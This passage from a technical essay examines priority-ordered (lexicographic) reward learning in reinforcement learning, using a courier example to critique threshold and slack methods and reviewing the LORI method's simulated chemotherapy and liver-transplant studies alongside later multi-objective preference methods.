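Thresholds can also make the right decision depend on the past. Suppose the courier must arrive within 30 minutes and prefers smooth roads if time allows. At a junction, the smooth road takes another 15 minutes and the rough one 10. If the courier has been driving for 12 minutes, it should take the smooth road, but after 18 minutes only the rough road is fast enough. An algorithm that chooses based only on the junction cannot get both decisions right. Adding the elapsed time to the state solves the problem but increases the number of states. According to Tercan and Prabhu, earlier researchers had already found that threshold-based learning fails when rewards for the first criterion accumulate along the way.

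Tercan and Prabhu describe a second kind of failure, which occurs when the first criterion is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad places on the way. Their example is a small maze, but the courier's problem is similar. Suppose a customer lives two moves away through the school zone, or four by a detour. Arriving is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the courier may wait.

With a threshold of 0.7, the final move counts as 0.7, and discounting reduces this to 0.63 one move earlier, below the threshold. Every earlier action therefore seems to fall short, so the agent concentrates on arriving quickly and drives through the school zone. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it also lowers the value of the final move. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold, including waiting, because the agent could always go later.

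Slack fails in a different way. At the start, going straight is worth 0.9, waiting one step and then going straight is worth 0.81, and the detour is worth 0.729, so any slack that permits the detour also permits waiting. Waiting keeps the courier out of the zone just as well as the detour does, so the second criterion doesn't distinguish between them, and the agent may wait forever. With a total slack of 0.2, the formula of Wray and colleagues lets each action lose only 0.02. This rules out waiting, but it also rules out the detour, even though the detour's total loss of 0.171 is within the total slack.

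Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy directly. Their algorithm improves the first criterion until it reaches its threshold, then improves the second using only changes that should not harm the first. In a maze of this kind, it succeeded in at least 90% of test runs for four of ten random seeds, and for seven of ten when the first criterion was to avoid penalties along the way. The method can solve the problem, but it is far from reliable.

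They also point out that a designer can replace a thresholded order with a series of budget problems, checking whether any policy meets the first threshold, then the first two, and so on until no policy meets them all. This requires no special learning algorithm, but the resulting policy may have to choose actions at random, because policies under a budget sometimes must.

### Three routes in a circle

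Slack has a further cost even when there is only one decision to make. Suppose the courier treats safety differences below 1 as ties and compares three routes, scored relative to an ordinary one:

| Route | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | −0.6 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.6 | −2 |

The fast and ordinary routes differ by only 0.6 on safety, which is too little to count, so the fast route wins on speed. The ordinary route beats the careful one in the same way. But the fast and careful routes differ by 1.2 on safety, which is enough to count, so the careful route beats the fast one. These preferences form a cycle, so neither a strict order nor a single score for each route can represent them.

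A planner that measures slack from the best available option still makes a choice, but the choice depends on what else is available. With all three routes open, the careful one is the safest. The fast route is ruled out because its safety score is lower by more than the slack of 1, and the courier takes the ordinary route because it is faster than the careful one. If roadworks then close the careful route, the ordinary route becomes the safest. The fast route is now within the slack, so the courier switches to it, even though the courier wasn't using the route that closed.

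The courier seems to prefer the ordinary route to the fast one on one map, and the fast route on the other. An observer who assumed a strict order would treat one of these choices as a mistake, although the courier followed the same rule both times.

Fixed thresholds do not have this problem, because the cap applies to each route separately. With safety capped at 0, the ordinary and careful routes tie on safety, and the ordinary route ranks first because it is faster. The fast route scores below the cap and ranks last. This order stays the same whichever routes are open.

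### Win, lose or tie

Hüyük and colleagues build slack into a model of how people choose, and use the model to learn the criteria and their order together. Their method, lexicographically ordered reward inference (LORI), learns from records of which of two alternatives someone preferred. The alternatives may be whole trajectories, but someone must have compared them in pairs, so demonstrations alone are not enough.

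The model has $k$ reward functions, $r_1$ to $r_k$, in order of priority. When someone compares alternatives $x$ and $y$, each criterion $i$ can favour $x$, favour $y$ or produce a tie. The probabilities are

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i)}}, \qquad P(x \prec_i y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(y)-r_i(x)-\varepsilon_i)}},$$

$$P(x \equiv_i y) = 1 - P(x \succ_i y) - P(x \prec_i y).$$

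The threshold $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference at which a win becomes more likely than not, and $\alpha_i$ measures how consistently the person applies it. The person prefers $x$ if some criterion favours it after all the more important ones have tied:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(x \succ_i y) \prod_{j<i} P(x \equiv_j y)$$

For example, suppose the threshold is 1 and $\alpha$ is 5 for both safety and speed, and one route is faster than another by 2 but less safe.

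| Safety disadvantage | Probability of preferring the faster route | Highest possible, however fast it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 7.6% |

The limits in the last column make the model lexicographic. A weighted sum has no such limits, so a large enough gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety. With a single criterion and no threshold, the formula reduces to the usual logistic model of choice. With several criteria, the thresholds $\varepsilon_i$ must be above zero. At zero, the probabilities of a win and a loss would add up to 1, so ties would be impossible and the lower criteria would never count.

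To fit the model, Hüyük and colleagues look for the reward functions and thresholds that make the recorded preferences most likely. If $n(x,y)$ is the number of times someone preferred $x$ to $y$, they maximise

$$\sum_{x,y} n(x,y)\,\ln P(x \succ y)$$

by gradient ascent. They can fix $\alpha$ at 1, because the rewards and thresholds can absorb any change of scale. The user chooses $k$ and the form of the reward functions. The search doesn't need to try the possible orders separately, because any function of that form can take any position.

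One advantage of slack is that the learner can in principle detect whether the second criterion includes a bonus for the first. Under a strict order, adding any multiple of the first criterion to the second changes no choices, as Hausner's theorem implies. With slack, two routes can count as tied on safety even though one is slightly safer, so a safety bonus in the second criterion would change some choices.

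The published formula seems to be incomplete, however, because it leaves some probability unassigned when all the criteria tie. Raising the last threshold can then only lower the probability of every recorded preference, so the best fit would always set that threshold to zero, yet in one of Hüyük and colleagues' studies it is 1.88. They also use the three routes to show that their model can produce cycles, and state that each winning probability is above one half at $\alpha=1$, but the formula gives 0.48 for the fast route against the ordinary one. Dividing the unassigned probability equally between the two routes raises this to 0.53, which suggests that they did this in their calculations. The printed formula still produces the cycle at $\alpha=5$, where the three probabilities are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.73.

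### A simulated cancer treatment

The first test of LORI was a simulation in which clinicians decide at each of 20 steps whether to give chemotherapy. Each treatment shrinks the tumour by 15% but also removes 40% of the patient's white blood cells, and both recover between treatments. The clinicians' first priority is to keep the average white-cell count at 5 or more, and their second is to keep the tumour small. They follow the best policy half the time and otherwise choose at random.

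Hüyük and colleagues generated 1,000 courses of treatment and had a simulated expert compare 1,000 pairs of them. They tested LORI against two methods that infer a single reward: T-REX, which uses the same comparisons, and Bayesian IRL, which uses only the treatments. They then trained a new treatment policy on each inferred reward. The table shows how many of 1,000 new comparisons each method predicted correctly, and how often the simulated expert preferred its policy to the clinicians'. The ranges show the variation over five runs.

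| | Correct predictions | Preferred to the clinicians' policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | 88.1% ± 1.0 | 65.6% ± 1.1 |
| T-REX | 89.1% ± 0.6 | 65.7% ± 1.2 |
| LORI | 92.4% ± 2.7 | 71.5% ± 3.8 |
| Best possible policy | – | 75.1% ± 1.3 |

LORI did best on average, but its results varied most. In direct comparisons, the expert preferred LORI's policy to T-REX's 68.9% of the time (±15 percentage points). The expert preferred the best possible policy to LORI's 62.0% of the time (±16). Five runs with this much variation are too few to measure LORI's advantage precisely.

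The comparison also favoured LORI in two ways. The simulated expert chose according to LORI's own model, including its thresholds. LORI could also cap each reward, for example at 5 for the white-cell count, whereas the other methods had to use uncapped weighted sums. A single reward with a cap might have narrowed the gap, but the study didn't test one.

When Hüyük and colleagues instead generated the comparisons from a single weighted sum, LORI predicted 96.9% correctly and T-REX 97.0%, so LORI's extra flexibility barely reduced its accuracy. In that test, the expert preferred LORI's policy to the supposedly optimal one 54% of the time. This is possible because a policy can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, so these percentages measure quality imperfectly.

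A further simulation tested how many criteria the model needs. The true preferences had ten criteria, and the learner saw 10,000 comparisons. Adding the second and third criteria to the model sharply reduced prediction error, but adding more than seven did not reduce it further. The tenth criterion matters only when the first nine tie, which is so rare that noise hides its effect. A learner may therefore find someone's most important criteria but has little chance of finding the least important ones.

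### Who gets the liver

The second study used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. When a liver becomes available, doctors may have to choose between the patient who would die soonest without it and the one who would gain the most life from it. Hüyük and colleagues estimated need and benefit for each patient and organ. Need was based on how many days the patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit was the number of days the transplant would add. Their data covered 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019 and 3,942 organs. They treated each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else who was waiting, which gave 2,450,718 comparisons.

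The number of comparisons overstates the evidence. The roughly 620 comparisons for each organ all come from the same decision, so the study has only 3,942 decisions to learn from.

T-REX inferred a single reward of $0.0086 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0137 \times \text{need}$, in which one day of need is worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI inferred

$$r_1 = 0.0001 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0139 \times \text{need}, \qquad r_2 = 0.0562 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0002 \times \text{need},$$

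with thresholds of 0.8944 and 1.8830. The first criterion is therefore almost entirely need, and the second almost entirely benefit. A difference in need reaches the first threshold at $0.8944/0.0139$, or about 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues give the figure as 65 and conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a larger gap, which guarantees the organ to the needier patient.

The model doesn't support a guarantee. At the threshold, need decides the matter only half the time, and its influence grows gradually beyond that point. If we ignore the very small weight on benefit in $r_1$, the model gives these limits:

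| Gap in need | Highest probability of preferring the less needy patient, however large the benefit |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 62% |
| 64 days | 50% |
| 100 days | 38% |
| 200 days | 13% |
| 300 days | 4% |

The inferred order matches the official procedure. As Hüyük and colleagues describe it, the system offers each organ according to the MELD score, which measures only how sick a patient is. The patient's clinicians may then refuse the offer and wait for an organ that would bring more benefit. So LORI has probably recovered a written rule rather than an unstated preference. This is a useful check on the method because the right answer was known, but it is much weaker evidence that the method could discover an unknown priority.

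It is also unclear what the 64 days represent, because the procedure, as the study describes it, does not treat patients within 64 days of each other as tied. The threshold may reflect refused offers, errors in the survival estimates, or differences between hospitals. The study reports no prediction accuracy for either model on the liver data, so we cannot tell whether the two ordered rewards explain the decisions better than the single reward.

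The procedure may instead be a ban on low-benefit matches, followed by a ranking on need. Clinicians would refuse any organ that would benefit their patient too little, so the liver would go to the neediest patient who would benefit enough. If refusals are rare, the decisions will look as if need came first. LORI could not have represented such a ban exactly, because the rewards in this study were weighted sums without caps.

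In both studies, the researchers also supplied the measures from which LORI built its criteria: white-cell count and tumour volume in one, need and benefit in the other. LORI had to learn how to combine the measures, where to set the thresholds and which combination came first. This is more than ordering a fixed list, but neither study tested whether LORI could discover a consideration that the researchers had not measured.

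### When people decline to choose

More recent methods also infer several rewards from comparisons, but they make different assumptions about how people combine those rewards. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that a person compares weighted sums of the rewards. In their theory, the number of comparisons needed to find the weights grows in proportion to the number of objectives and quadruples when the allowed error halves. But their model cannot in general represent a strict priority, because a weighted sum cannot.

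In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert who compares two trajectories prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. Two trajectories are incomparable if each is better on some objective, such as when one is faster and the other safer. Other methods often discard "incomparable" answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence about where the objectives conflict.

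Their model gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The score for preferring an option is half the sum of its advantages on all the objectives, and the score for "incomparable" grows with the spread of those advantages. With one choice of constants, an option that is better by 2 on each of two objectives is preferred 73% of the time. If it is better by 2 on one and worse by 2 on the other, the answer is "incomparable" 82% of the time.

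This flexibility makes fitting harder. The model must make "incomparable" a likely answer when the first option is much faster and the second much safer, and equally likely when the two are swapped. Halfway between these cases, the options are equal, so "equally good" must be the most likely answer. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more objectives can meet these requirements and also have a convex fitting problem, where any local optimum is also a global optimum. They also assume that the number of objectives is known.

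Neither method would recover a priority order. Someone with a strict order can rank any two options that differ on some criterion, so they would never call a pair incomparable. Their answers would give Drago and colleagues' model no evidence that speed and safety conflict, even though the two do conflict and the person has a firm rule for resolving it.

### Back to the courier's trips

LORI and these two later methods all learn from comparisons, whereas the observers have only the courier's trips. The liver study suggests a way to turn trips into comparisons, because its waiting list showed exactly who had been passed over. A map can likewise show which routes the courier passed over, if the observers assume that the courier considered and rejected every route not taken. The trips along the middle route then give two comparisons, with the courier preferring it to both the short route and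 the long one.

If the criteria are unknown, the observers learn very little from these comparisons. A criterion that gives the middle route 1 point and the others 0 explains both comparisons but doesn't predict choices on another map. To learn a criterion that applies to other maps, the observers need choices in which the same features, such as schools, tolls and minutes, appear in different combinations.

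Hüyük and colleagues regard constraint inference as the special case in which the first criterion records only whether a trip obeys the constraints and the second is the known reward. Demonstrations can be enough in this case because the known reward identifies the routes the courier would have taken without the constraints. Observers who don't know that the courier values time have no reason to find the detour surprising.
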